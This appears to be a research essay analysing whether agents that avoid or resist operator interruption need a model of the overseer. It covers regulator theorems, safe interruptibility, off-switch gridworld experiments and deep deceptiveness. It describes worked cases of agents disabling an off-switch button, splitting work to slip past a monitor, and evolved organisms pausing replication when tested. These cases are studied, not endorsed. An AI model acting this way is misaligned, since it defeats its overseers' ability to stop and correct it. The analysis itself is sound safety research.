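If an operator stops a job with probability 0.001 at each step, the bound for a deterministic agent is more than six times that probability. Richens and colleagues note that, in general, an agent may not have to learn low-probability transitions. Here, even an optimal agent would make the same choices on the proof's goals for any probability from 0 to 2.7%, because "no interventions in 25 attempts" would still be the better bet. An agent unaware of the operator would therefore do just as well on those goals.

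The operator matters more over a long job, since she has a 63% chance of stopping the agent within 1,000 steps. But the agent would need to be competent at goals with a depth of about 204,000 for the bound to fall to a tenth of the true probability.

Other goals could test the robot's knowledge of a rare event at a lower depth. Suppose the environment contains a fair coin, and the robot must bet on either being stopped on its next attempt or tossing ten heads in a row (a probability of 1/1024). The failure rate is relative to the best possible chance of success, however small, so a robot with δ = 0.02 has to judge which outcome is likelier unless their probabilities are within 2% of each other. Competence up to depth 51 includes this goal by definition, so in such an environment it requires more than the bound reflects. But few developers would train an agent on bets that it wins by being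 stopped, and ordinary work may give it no reason to learn which outcome is likelier.

### Permanent shutdown

The theorem requires that every state can be reached from every other. A pause satisfies this as long as someone might restart the agent, but a permanent shutdown doesn't, because the agent can't return from it to try again.

Suppose that after each departure by the gate, the guard switches the robot off for good with probability p. The robot can complete ten departures only if the first nine are safe. For k = 0, turning left succeeds if all ten are safe, with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, and turning right succeeds if the tenth ends in shutdown, with probability (1 − p)⁹p. For any higher k, turning right can't succeed, so the robot's choices show only whether p is above one half. If p were 0.9, the procedure would return 0.1.

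This defeats the proof, but the inspector could still learn something about p from a different set of goals. It could use the narrower kind and offer a choice between a shutdown after the first departure and 25 safe departures. An optimal robot prefers the shutdown only if p is above about 0.09. Smaller probabilities would need other comparisons, such as the one with coin tosses. In practice, an agent can't learn about its own permanent shutdown by going through it repeatedly, so anything it knows about it must come from elsewhere, such as the fate of other agents or written descriptions.

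Cifuentes keeps the assumption that every state is reachable, as does Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments.

### Overseers who learn

Both results also assume fixed transition probabilities. If the guard at first locks the doors after one departure in ten, but does so more often each time the robot gets past him, there is no single p to recover.

The probabilities become fixed again if the state includes the number of times the robot has got past the guard, up to 20, after which he always locks the doors. The chance that he locks them is then constant for each count, so stationarity holds. But if he never forgets, the count never goes down, and a robot that has got past him four times can't return to the state in which it had done so three times, which violates reachability. Both assumptions hold only if the guard can forget, or if a newcomer who starts from zero can replace him.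 The robot would also have to see the count, or at least infer it, which raises the problem of partial observation.

Nayebi's bets at a range of known odds, which also work under partial observation, avoid this conflict. After a given history, the agent chooses between a bet that the doors will be locked if it leaves by the gate and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most

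2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

A single departure settles each bet, so the robot never has to return to an earlier state. A bet can end in permanent shutdown, and the hidden state can include whatever the guard has learned. The memory bound described earlier implies that if the guard's being alert or inattentive reverses the correct bet often enough, a robot with low regret must also store which of the two the guard is.

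The method is still too coarse for rare interventions. With ten lotteries and no regret, the bound allows a typical error of 0.05. Each estimate also applies only to one history and one course of action, so the inspector would have to offer the bets again whenever the guard learned something new.

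## Theorems on which almost any regulator has a model

The results so far apply only to restricted classes of regulator, such as agents with a wide range of skills or controllers that cancel a disturbance perfectly. Two results from 2025 drop nearly all of these restrictions. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, although those beliefs can be empty. Ruffini argues that a regulator which makes its world's output much simpler very probably shares information with that world. This would give "model" more content, but one step in the argument fails.

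### Two coupled machines

Virgo and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that run in steps. The agent's internal state x determines its action r(x). The environment, in state y, receives the action, moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading s. The agent then moves to state u(x, s), and the cycle repeats.

The good set G consists of acceptable pairs (x, y). It can concern the environment, as with a thermostat, or the agent itself, as with an animal that keeps its own temperature steady. For an AI agent that resists shutdown, G could contain every pair in which the agent is still running. In all three cases, the theorem yields beliefs about the environment.

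Success also depends on how the two machines start. A *regulating set* Q is a non-empty part of G that the machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

### From regulating to believing

Once an observer has chosen Q, the belief B(x) attributed to the agent in state x is the set of all y for which (x, y) is in Q.

Suppose a consistent reasoner knows only that the environment is in one of the states in B(x). She knows which action the agent took, sees the reading s, and works out which states the environment could be in next. The agent's next belief must include all of those states. It may include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget. The beliefs must also imply success, so every y in B(x) must form an acceptable pair with x.

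By the theorem, Q is a regulating set exactly when the beliefs meet these conditions and at least one belief is non-empty. The proof has three steps.

1. Take any state x and any y in B(x). One step later the machines are in some pair (x′, y′). They never leave Q exactly if, in every such case, (x′, y′) is also in Q, which means that y′ is in B(x′). For a given reading, these y′ are the states that the reasoner would still consider possible. So staying in Q and updating consistently are the same condition.
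2. Q lies inside G exactly if, for every x, each y in B(x) forms an acceptable pair with x. This is the condition that the beliefs imply success.
3. Q is non-empty exactly if B(x) is non-empty for some x.

Each step works in both directions, so regulating and having such beliefs are equivalent. The proof is short because B contains the same information as Q, sorted by the agent's state. Virgo and colleagues call the beliefs the regulating set "in disguise". Unlike the earlier Bayesian reading by Baltieri and colleagues, the theorem doesn't need the assumptions of the internal model principle or an agent that observes everything. But it covers only systems without randomness, and Virgo and colleagues don't consider the extension to systems with randomness obvious.

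### An agent with two states

Suppose an AI agent runs its job on server 1 or server 2. An operator closes server 1 on days 1 and 2 of a four-day cycle, and server 2 on days 3 and 4. Each evening she posts a notice naming the server she will close the next day, and the agent moves to the other server or stays there if it is already on it. The agent's only internal state is the server it is using. A pair of a day and a server is good if the server is open that day.

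| Agent's server | Day | Server named in the notice | Agent's next server | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The four good pairs lead only to one another, so they form a regulating set. The agent "believes" it is day 1 or 2 when it is on server 2, and day 3 or 4 when it is on server 1.

Suppose the agent is on server 2 and the notice names server 1. A reasoner who had narrowed the day to 1 or 2 would conclude that today is day 1 and tomorrow is day 2. But the agent stays on server 2, where its belief is still "day 1 or 2". It has forgotten part of what the notice revealed, which the definition permits.

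The definition of a good regulator is easy to satisfy because it requires only one regulating set, however small. Suppose the operator might also retire, after which nobody closes a server. An agent that never leaves server 2 then counts as a good regulator, because it succeeds forever if she has already retired, and the belief attributed to it is that she has. If she is still working, its job stops on day 3. A claim about resistance therefore has to specify a regulating set in which the overseer is active.

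### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues' doorstop and detective are at opposite extremes of the range of possible models. The doorstop has only one internal state, so its unchanging belief is the whole regulating set. That set may be very complicated, for example if people move around the building in complicated ways, but the doorstop contains none of this complexity. An AI job on a server that no operator can reach is similar.

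Suppose the detective has four suspects and must never accuse an innocent one. One clue reveals whether the culprit is left-handed, and another reveals whether the culprit had a key. Together they leave one suspect, whom she accuses. Under the largest regulating set, her belief shrinks from four suspects to two and then to one. A colleague who never accuses anyone also avoids accusing the innocent, but under the largest regulating set his belief includes all four suspects whatever he hears.

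Virgo and colleagues attribute the difference to how *intertwined* the agent and its environment are. The detective succeeds through feedback between what she knows and what happens around her, while the doorstop only has to be in place. They expect many systems, including Braitenberg's light-avoiding vehicles, to fall between these two, but they offer no measure of intertwinedness. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model, because a model would not help a designer who needs a doorstop.

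### Beliefs that the observer supplies

An observer has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of treating a system as an agent with beliefs and goals to make sense of its behaviour.

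The server example shows how much freedom this leaves the observer. Let the environment's state include the operator's motive, which never changes and is either to save electricity or to contain an agent she distrusts. If the regulating set includes both motives, the observer interprets the agent as having no opinion about which one she has. But because her motive is fixed, the pairs in which she distrusts the agent also form a regulating set. An observer who chooses that set interprets the agent as certain that she distrusts it. Another observer can equally well choose the pairs in which she wants to save electricity, and interpret the agent as certain of that.

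Both beliefs are about the overseer's mind, which puts them in the fourth grade, but the agent consists of one instruction to avoid the server named in the notice. Its program is the same under either interpretation, so examining all of it couldn't show which belief the agent has. The same program would also work if a maintenance timer posted the notices, and applying the theorem would then mean attributing beliefs about a timer to the agent.

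The observer can attribute only beliefs that change as a consistent reasoner's would. Suppose the observer interprets the agent as certain, whenever it is on server 2, that it is day 1. After that evening's notice, a consistent reasoner would be certain that it is day 2. But the agent stays on server 2, so on this interpretation it would still be certain that it is day 1, and the interpretation must be rejected. Inspection can therefore rule out some beliefs about an overseer, but it can't single out one of those that remain.

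Virgo and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the observer's role, such as studying every possible division into agent and environment or scoring interpretations numerically. For living things, the good set could be all states in which the system still exists. For an AI, this would make staying in operation the goal, but it would leave the operator's motive as open as before.

### Regulation as compression

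Ruffini defines a model using *Kolmogorov complexity* rather than attributed beliefs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a thousand ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A list of a thousand coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a thousand bits, because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

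The world W and the regulator R are programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps and produce a log. The log has complexity a with the regulator on and b with the null regulator, which sends only zeros, so R is good in Ruffini's sense if the gap Δ = b − a is positive. The information that the two programs share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest program that describes both. R contains a model of W if M is positive, apart from small error terms.

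Suppose an operator tosses coins to make a list of the hours in which she will stop an agent's job, then follows it. Without a regulator, the log of running and stopped hours over 1,000 hours has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. If a regulator keeps the job running throughout, the log is 1,000 ones. If that log has a complexity of 20 bits, Δ is about 980.

Ruffini gives every program a prior probability of 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra bit halves it. Once someone has seen the log, the probability of a particular pair (W,R) that produces it is about 2^(a − K(W,R)). By the definition of M, K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M. The world's program prints the unregulated log when run with the null regulator, so K(W) is at least b, up to a constant. Substituting this and dropping K(R) gives

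P(W,R | log) ≤ C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C depends only on the programming language. Every bit by which M falls short of Δ halves the bound. Ruffini takes this to mean that a large gap makes regulators with little information about the world very unlikely.

### A program that clamps the output

Ruffini's appendix describes a world that multiplies its output by whatever the regulator sends. A regulator that sends only zeros makes the log all zeros without any information about the world. This does not yet test the bound, because that regulator is the null regulator, so Δ is 0.

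The example becomes a real test if the operator's system has a lockout switch, so that a signal of 1 in the first hour disables all her later stops. The regulator sends that signal and then does nothing. The gap is 980 bits, as before. If the regulator's program is 10 bits long, M can't be much more than 10 bits, since a program can't share more information than it contains. The bound for this pair is C · 2^−970.

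The bound is correct. The operator's list is one of 2^1000 possible lists, so any theory that specifies the exact list has a tiny probability. But the same regulator defeats her no matter which list she uses.

### From one pair to all pairs

Ruffini goes on to claim, as a consequence of the bound, that

P(M ≤ Δ − k | log, b) ≤ C′ · 2^−k for every k ≥ 0.

This claim is about all the pairs with little shared information as a group, but the bound applies to each pair separately. The paper doesn't add up the pairs, and the version published in 2026 makes the same claim.

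In the lockout example, suppose everything except the operator's list takes 50 bits to describe. Each pair then has a complexity of about 1,050 bits and a probability of about 2^(20 − 1050) = 2^−1030. With 2^1000 possible lists, the pairs have a combined probability of about 2^−30. Nearly all of the lists are about as complex as the original, so taking b into account doesn't remove them. Ruffini's claim limits their combined probability to at most C′ · 2^−970. If the log covers 2,000 hours, the combined probability is still about 2^−30, but the claimed limit falls to C′ · 2^−1970. No fixed C′ is large enough for logs of every length, so the claim is false in general.

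A theorem in the appendix contains a similar mistake. According to the theorem, programs k bits longer than the shortest one have a total probability of at most about 2^−k. But a program can include bits it never uses, so there can be nearly 2^k programs of that length, and their total probability needn't shrink at that rate.

The bound doesn't favour informed regulators even for a single pair. Ruffini notes that a sharper version has the extra factor 2^−K(R). Since M can exceed K(R) only by small error terms, the sharper bound is never much above C · 2^−Δ, however much information the regulator shares with the world. The penalty comes from the world's complexity and applies to well-informed regulators too.

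The agent that reads notices can succeed with a short program. If the operator chooses the server by tossing a coin but posts a notice each evening, the agent can still keep its job running for 1,000 days. Its program need not contain any of her choices, because the agent learns each one in time and can then forget it. If Ruffini's claim were true, a regulator would almost always need a program about as long as the gap it produces.

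A later paper, *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), builds a definition of agency on the disputed claim that a regulator carries a model of what it regulates, citing the "Algorithmic Regulator Theorem" for that claim.

### When success does require information

Part of Ruffini's argument still holds if there is no switch and no notice, and each different sequence of choices by the agent produces a different log. If the agent's choices are random and unrelated to the operator's list, Ruffini shows that the chance of shortening the log's description by Δ bits is at most 2^(1 − Δ). For 10 bits, the bound is 1 in 512. An agent that achieves such unlikely reductions over hundreds of hours has almost certainly obtained information about the list.

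LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) identify similar conditions in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. A regulator needs a path that carries information from challenge to response when the challenges are unpredictable, different challenges require different responses, and no other path carries that information to the output. The lockout switch doesn't meet the second condition, because one response works against every list. The notices meet all three. If the operator tosses a fair coin each evening, an agent that picks the open server 90% of the time needs at least 0.53 bits of information per day to pass from her choice to its own.

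That information can pass through the agent without being stored, and it does not guarantee success. LuValle and colleagues construct controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results. For example, an agent that always moves to the server named in the notice uses one bit a day, as the successful agent does, but its job never runs.

They measure such paths by intervening at random and recording what changes. An inspector could do the same by altering some notices and watching where the agent goes. This would show that the notices influence the agent, but not that the agent has information about who writes them.

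### Attributed and contained models

The beliefs that Virgo and colleagues attribute to a regulator are an *attributed* model, which depends on an observer's choices. A *contained* model is information in the system itself that an inspector could find and alter, such as the delivery robot's stored bit about the guard's schedule. The world model of Richens and colleagues is closer to a contained model, because the agent's policy determines it once the goals are given.

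Ruffini's shared information, M, is a contained model in a broad sense. Once someone has chosen the boundary between the agent and its world, M depends only on their two programs, up to a constant. But M is a single number for the whole world, though Ruffini divides it into information about the controlled equipment and information about outside influences. An agent that evades an operator might share thousands of bits with the servers' file system and none with the operator.

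M and Δ also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every string. Ruffini proposes estimating them with a file compressor, with the regulator switched on and off, and comparing the results with those of random regulators. But a compressor gives only an upper limit on complexity. If the operator generates a million-hour list from a short seed with a standard random-number program, the compressed list will be about a million bits long, although the program and the seed would fit in a few thousand. The measured gap could then be hundreds of times too large.

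The choice of log can also hide resistance. Suppose that without the regulator, the operator stops the job in the first hour and it never restarts. The log is all zeros, while an agent that defeats her every time produces a log of all ones. Both logs are equally simple, so Δ is about 0 and the agent doesn't count as a regulator. An agent that defeats her only occasionally makes the log more complex, so Δ is negative.

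If an AI resists an overseer who is part of its environment, and succeeds indefinitely from some starting point, the theorem of Virgo and colleagues guarantees that it has a consistent set of beliefs about her, though these may be as empty as the doorstop's. Ruffini's theorem doesn't guarantee any particular amount of shared information between the agent and its world. Measuring that amount directly would require a program for the agent and another for its world, including the overseer, and nobody has a program for the overseer.

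## Learners that avoid interruption by trial and error

A system can learn to avoid its overseer without having a model of her or even predicting what she will do. It only has to record how well its actions have worked and repeat the ones that worked best. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent receives a numerical reward after each step, and training adjusts its policy to increase the total reward. A *model-free* learner does this without estimating how the environment responds to each action.

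### A detour that pays

Suppose a warehouse robot gains 50 points when it reaches a goal and loses 1 point at every step. The direct route takes 6 steps, so it yields 44 points if the robot is not interrupted. But in half of the runs, an operator holds the robot on the tile it reaches at the third step until the run is cut off at 20 steps, which leaves it with −20 points. A 10-step detour passes over a button that prevents the operator from holding the robot, so it always yields 40 points.

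A learner that records what actually happens finds that the direct route averages

½ × 44 + ½ × (−20) = 12 points.

The detour is better, so after enough runs the robot takes it every time, and the operator can no longer hold it.

This learner needs to store only the two averages. The interference has lowered one of them by 32 points, to 12, but the learner cannot tell from that average that an operator exists, that she acts in half of the runs, or that the button is connected to her. The learner is barely above the first grade, response to effects, because its average mixes the size of the interference with everything else about the route.

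The interference also has to be fairly frequent. If the operator holds the robot in a fraction q of the runs, the direct route averages 44 − 64q, which is below 40 only if q is more than 1/16.

### Two ways to value an action

A learner can also value each action as if the robot's own later choices would always take effect. When the operator stops the robot, it would have chosen to go on, so the learner values the action as if it had. The direct route is then worth 44 and the alternative 40, so the robot takes the direct route no matter how often she stops it.

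*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows that two standard algorithms differ in whether they learn to avoid interruption. In the paper's example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and carries it indoors. A learner that counts these shutdowns as part of its task has more reason to stay inside.

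Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, instead of an event in its environment. Once the operator presses the button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stand still", with probability θ, and its own policy otherwise. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually chooses actions as if nobody would interrupt it again.

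Both algorithms keep a table Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, they move the entry towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent takes next

The factor γ sets the weight of later rewards and is 1 in the warehouse example. On the tile, going forward is worth 47 points, and being stuck for the remaining 17 steps is worth −17. Sarsa averages over what actually follows, which gives 15, and the three steps to the tile reduce the value of the direct route to 12. Q-learning uses the larger value, 47, so it values the direct route at 44.

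Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also made Sarsa safely interruptible by changing its update to use an action drawn from the learner's own policy in place of any action the operator forces. The tables of Q-learning and Sarsa have the same size and format, with no entry for the operator, and whether the learner avoids her depends on one term in the update rule.

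An agent can avoid interruption using only a table of payoffs, while one that models its surroundings in detail can still accept it. Orseau and Armstrong show how to make even an idealised agent, which learns to act optimally in any deterministic computable environment, safely interruptible.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that every state can be reached from every other, which permanent shutdown violates. They also assume that the learner tries every action infinitely often. Interruptions that always took effect could prevent this, so θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to start below 1 and rise. Under one schedule that the proof allows, θ = 1 − 1/ln t, the robot would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps.

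The learner must also not treat an interruption as the end of its task. Suppose that when the operator stops the robot, the run ends as soon as the robot steps onto the tile. Q-learning then records a total of −3 for half of the direct runs, values the direct route at 20.5 and takes the detour. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) raises this problem with simply switching off learning when someone presses the button. It instead proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it seems to go on acting and collecting reward.

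### The off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the problem in a small grid laid out like the warehouse example. They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the results of its current policy, learned to press the button that disables interruptions. Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions.

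Rainbow passed only after a small change to its code. When the interruption forced the agent to move up into a wall, the update had to credit "up", the action the agent took, instead of "left", the action it had chosen.

The warehouse example shows why this matters. The robot spends 17 steps on the tile in a held run and one in a free run. If the learner credits all of these to "forward", 17 of every 18 records show that going forward leads nowhere. The value x of going forward then satisfies

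x = (1/18) × 47 + (17/18) × (x − 1),

so x = 30. The direct route is worth 27, and the robot takes the detour. If the learner also counts the cut-off as an ending, x falls to 15 and the route to 12, as with Sarsa. A detail of bookkeeping therefore decides whether the robot disables the operator's control.

These results suggested that *on-policy* learners, which evaluate the policy they are following, adapt to interruptions, while *off-policy* learners such as Q-learning ignore them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found that this division doesn't predict the outcome. One on-policy extension of Sarsa ends up matching Q-learning, while other on-policy methods behave differently. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), which studies drones whose operators sometimes take over, still describes this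 research as the closest formal account of such interruptions.

### Newer tests and definitions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a later, stricter definition of interruptibility, which requires that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. It advises developers to put these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, which would take the button out of the warehouse robot's reach. But a learner could still avoid places where people tend to stop it, as the robot that stays indoors does.

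In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written description of an off-switch grid with a direct route of 8 steps and a detour of 12 steps that crossed the button. When told only to reach the target efficiently, the model took the detour in its successful runs. The description covered how actions work, so the model may have planned this route without any trials. In another condition, the model got a one-bit warning each time it stepped onto the button and could revise its own instructions between rounds, and it switched to the direct route.

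One rule this process produced was "avoid cell B: it is a dangerous hazard. Cell I is safe". The rule mentions neither an operator nor an interruption, so an agent can learn to leave an off-switch alone without any more information about people than it needs to disable one. The experiment used only three random seeds, and results for a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, varied widely.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models the original grids without explaining the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the maximum on the hidden safety measure by walking straight onto the interruption tile. In its written reasoning, the model mistook the tile for an item to collect, and when it was interrupted, it concluded that it had picked the item up. An agent can therefore score well on this test without noticing the interruption.

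Trainers can also choose rewards that remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in grids where pressing a button makes the run longer. Their reward function encourages the agent to choose at random between run lengths and to collect as many coins as it can within whichever length it chooses. The trained agents did both nearly optimally.

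Sometimes trainers want the agent to avoid interventions, because they treat each one as a sign of bad behaviour. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies learners that get −1 for each emergency stop and 0 otherwise. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander when it descended too fast near the ground, and the learner avoided stops by never approaching the ground. The best policy is the only one that avoids all stops if the supervisor stops every departure from it, but many useless policies also avoid them if she stops only one particular mistake. Pronovost and colleagues address this by keeping the learner close to an earlier policy that already has some skill at the task.

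The lander's payoffs contain more information about the overseer than the warehouse robot's do. A stop ends the run, so without discounting, the value of an action is minus the probability that the supervisor will stop the run after it. A table of these values records how likely she is to intervene, given the situation and what the lander does, so it reaches the third grade, information about the overseer's behaviour. The grade a payoff table reaches therefore depends on what the rewards measure, even if the learning rule stays the same.

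### Opponents who adapt

The operators in these examples keep to fixed habits. Now suppose that in each round an agent picks one of two servers while an operator, who can't see its choice, closes one of them. The job runs if she has closed the other server. This is the game of *matching pennies*. If the agent uses server 1 with probability p and she closes it with probability q, the job runs with probability

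p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

When p = ½, this equals ½ for any q. So an agent that tosses a fair coin succeeds half the time, even against an operator who has studied it for years, and it needs no information about her. If it instead used server 1 in 70% of rounds, she could close that server every time and limit its success rate to 30%.

Leike and colleagues included a similar contest. The agent chooses between two boxes. A "foe", which has the only predictive model in the contest, uses the agent's past choices to predict the next one and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose. A2C learned to choose at random and did almost as well as possible. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until one of its random exploratory moves took it left or right. This worked until the training schedule reduced such moves to 1% of steps.

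A coin-tossing agent can't take advantage of a careless operator. If she closes server 1 in 70% of rounds, always using server 2 would succeed 70% of the time, but tossing a coin still succeeds only 50% of the time. The *Hedge* algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, does well against both kinds of operator. For each action i, it keeps a running total Lᵢ of the losses the action would have had so far, with each round's loss between 0 and 1. It then picks action i with probability proportional to e^(−ηLᵢ), where η sets how strongly past losses count.

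Here *regret* means the agent's expected total loss minus that of the single action that turned out best. With N actions and T rounds, a suitable η keeps the regret at or below

√(T ln N / 2).

For two servers and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59 failures. If the operator closes server 1 in 70% of the rounds and server 2 in the rest, the best fixed choice fails 3,000 times and Hedge fails at most 3,059 times on average. If she adapts to the agent's past choices, she still closes one of the servers at most 5,000 times, so Hedge fails at most 5,059 times on average.

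The proof follows the sum of the weights, W = Σ e^(−ηLᵢ), which starts at N. When the agent's expected loss in a round is ℓ, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma implies that ln W changes by at most −ηℓ + η²/8. Let A be the agent's total expected loss and B the total loss of the best action. After T rounds, ln W is at most ln N − ηA + η²T/8. It is also at least −ηB, because W includes the best action's weight. Combining the two gives

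A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and η = √(8 ln N / T) turns the right-hand side into the bound above.

Hedge's two totals count how often the operator has closed each server. They are a model of the disturbance (the second grade of model), but not of how she reacts to the agent. The guarantee holds even if she knows the algorithm, as long as she commits to a move before the agent makes its random choice. If she moves last, she can still stop every job, as in the earlier server example.

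Regret is also a low standard because it compares Hedge only with the best *fixed* action. If the operator alternates which server is closed, either fixed choice fails half the time. Hedge can therefore fail about 5,000 times and still have almost no regret, although an agent that stored the alternating pattern would never fail.

More seriously, regret treats the operator's moves as fixed. Suppose she loses patience after the agent's hundredth escape and permanently closes its account. Every server is then equally useless, so the regret stops growing even though the agent loses every remaining round. If the agent had sometimes let her stop it, it might still be running. The guarantee is useful only if the agent loses just one round when it fails and can play the next.

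It also needs many rounds. For a single round, the bound is 0.59, while tossing a coin keeps the regret at 0.5 or less.

### Problem-solving that gets round people

An agent that solves problems by reasoning may also avoid interruption without considering the people who could interrupt it. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares argues that deceptive behaviour can arise from a combination of useful thoughts, none of which is about deceiving anyone. On his account, whether a plan misleads people depends partly on the situation in which the agent carries it out, so deceptiveness isn't a simple property of a thought that training could find and remove.

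For example, suppose a monitor alerts an operator when any job has run for four hours, and she then ends the job. An agent trained never to think about evading people investigates why its job keeps failing. It finds that each failure comes after four hours, so it splits the work into three-hour pieces, as an engineer might on unreliable hardware. The monitor sends no alert, and the operator believes that nothing long is running. The agent has a model of the disturbance, the four-hour limit, but has not thought about the operator.

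Soares notes in the same post that deception matters to him mainly as an example of broader problems. The argument applies equally to an agent that gets around a restriction without misleading anyone.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes a real case from a simpler process. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, pause replication there and resume it after release. Making the test harder to detect didn't solve the problem. Ofria eventually solved it by watching for the specific behaviour he didn't want and shutting it down as it began. The post concludes that the deception was a property of the environment and its overseer more than of the organisms.

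One commenter on Soares's post thought the system in his example was bound to fail because its intelligence served some other goal and avoiding deception was only an added restriction. The commenter thought a system that, on reflection, wanted to be helpful and docile would use the same intelligence to keep its overseers informed. The commenter wasn't sure that rewards and penalties could produce such a desire, and someone replied that this was implausible.

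Another commenter, in a related discussion, argued more cautiously that deception arises if a system has a goal, deceiving people is a good strategy for achieving it, and nothing in the system prevents it from finding and using that strategy. How often this happens in practice is then largely a quantitative question. This version seems better, because a thought experiment can show that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common.

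The argument also shows less than the payoff examples do about what an agent can lack. The agent that split its job needed a good deal of information about computers. If it is also competent at enough goals that involve the operator, the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that its policy encodes how she behaves, even if this chain of thought doesn't use that information.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

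"Model-free" describes how a learner is trained, but the trained network may still contain predictions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and it trained for 250 million steps without being given a model of the game.

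The experimenters trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to revise them when a route was blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

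To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They altered the network's activations to represent the short route as one the agent would never take and the start of the long route as its next move. Depending on which layer they altered, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

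This is strong evidence that reward alone can produce a plan that an inspector can find and alter. It comes mainly from one type of network playing Sokoban, a game without chance, hidden information or an opponent. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. The plans concern boxes and the agent's own moves. If an operator's reactions mattered as much to the reward as the positions of the boxes, a similar network might learn to predict those reactions, but nobody has shown this in Sokoban.

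The warehouse example proves that a learner can avoid interruption without a model of the operator. It doesn't show that a large network trained by trial and error will lack one, because a recurrent network, unlike a table of payoffs, can contain such a model.

### New, rare and final interference

Planning helps when interference changes. In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, walls appeared or disappeared during a level, and the agent formed a new plan. A learner that stores only payoffs has to fail before it changes its behaviour. Suppose the warehouse operator leaves the direct route alone and starts holding the robot on the detour in every run. If the robot moves its value for a route one tenth of the way towards each new result, the detour's value falls from 40 to 34, then 28.6. It takes six failures for the value to drop below the 12 stored for the direct route.

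Leike and colleagues found that even a small change to the environment can make a trained learner fail. They trained A2C and Rainbow to cross a bridge over lava, then moved the bridge by one cell. Both often failed, either running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall for a whole run. This is consistent with the result from the foe's room, where the agents could learn to randomise because they trained against the foe itself.

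Interference can also be too rare to learn from. If an operator intervenes in one run in 1,000, a learner has a 61% chance of completing 500 runs without experiencing it. This matters little if the intervention only causes a delay, because a rare delay barely lowers the average reward. But if the intervention switches the learner off for good, the loss is large and the learner has no earlier experience of it to learn from.

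In another of their grids, touching water breaks the robot. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. They could learn from these failures because the simulation started a new run each time, whereas a physical robot would have broken the first time it entered the water.

Trial and error can work even when a failure ends an agent, as long as the learning process continues. Deletion was final for each of Ofria's mutants, but the population adapted because others survived. A developer who restarts an agent after every shutdown and continues its training provides the repeated trials that the agent would not get if its first shutdown were permanent.

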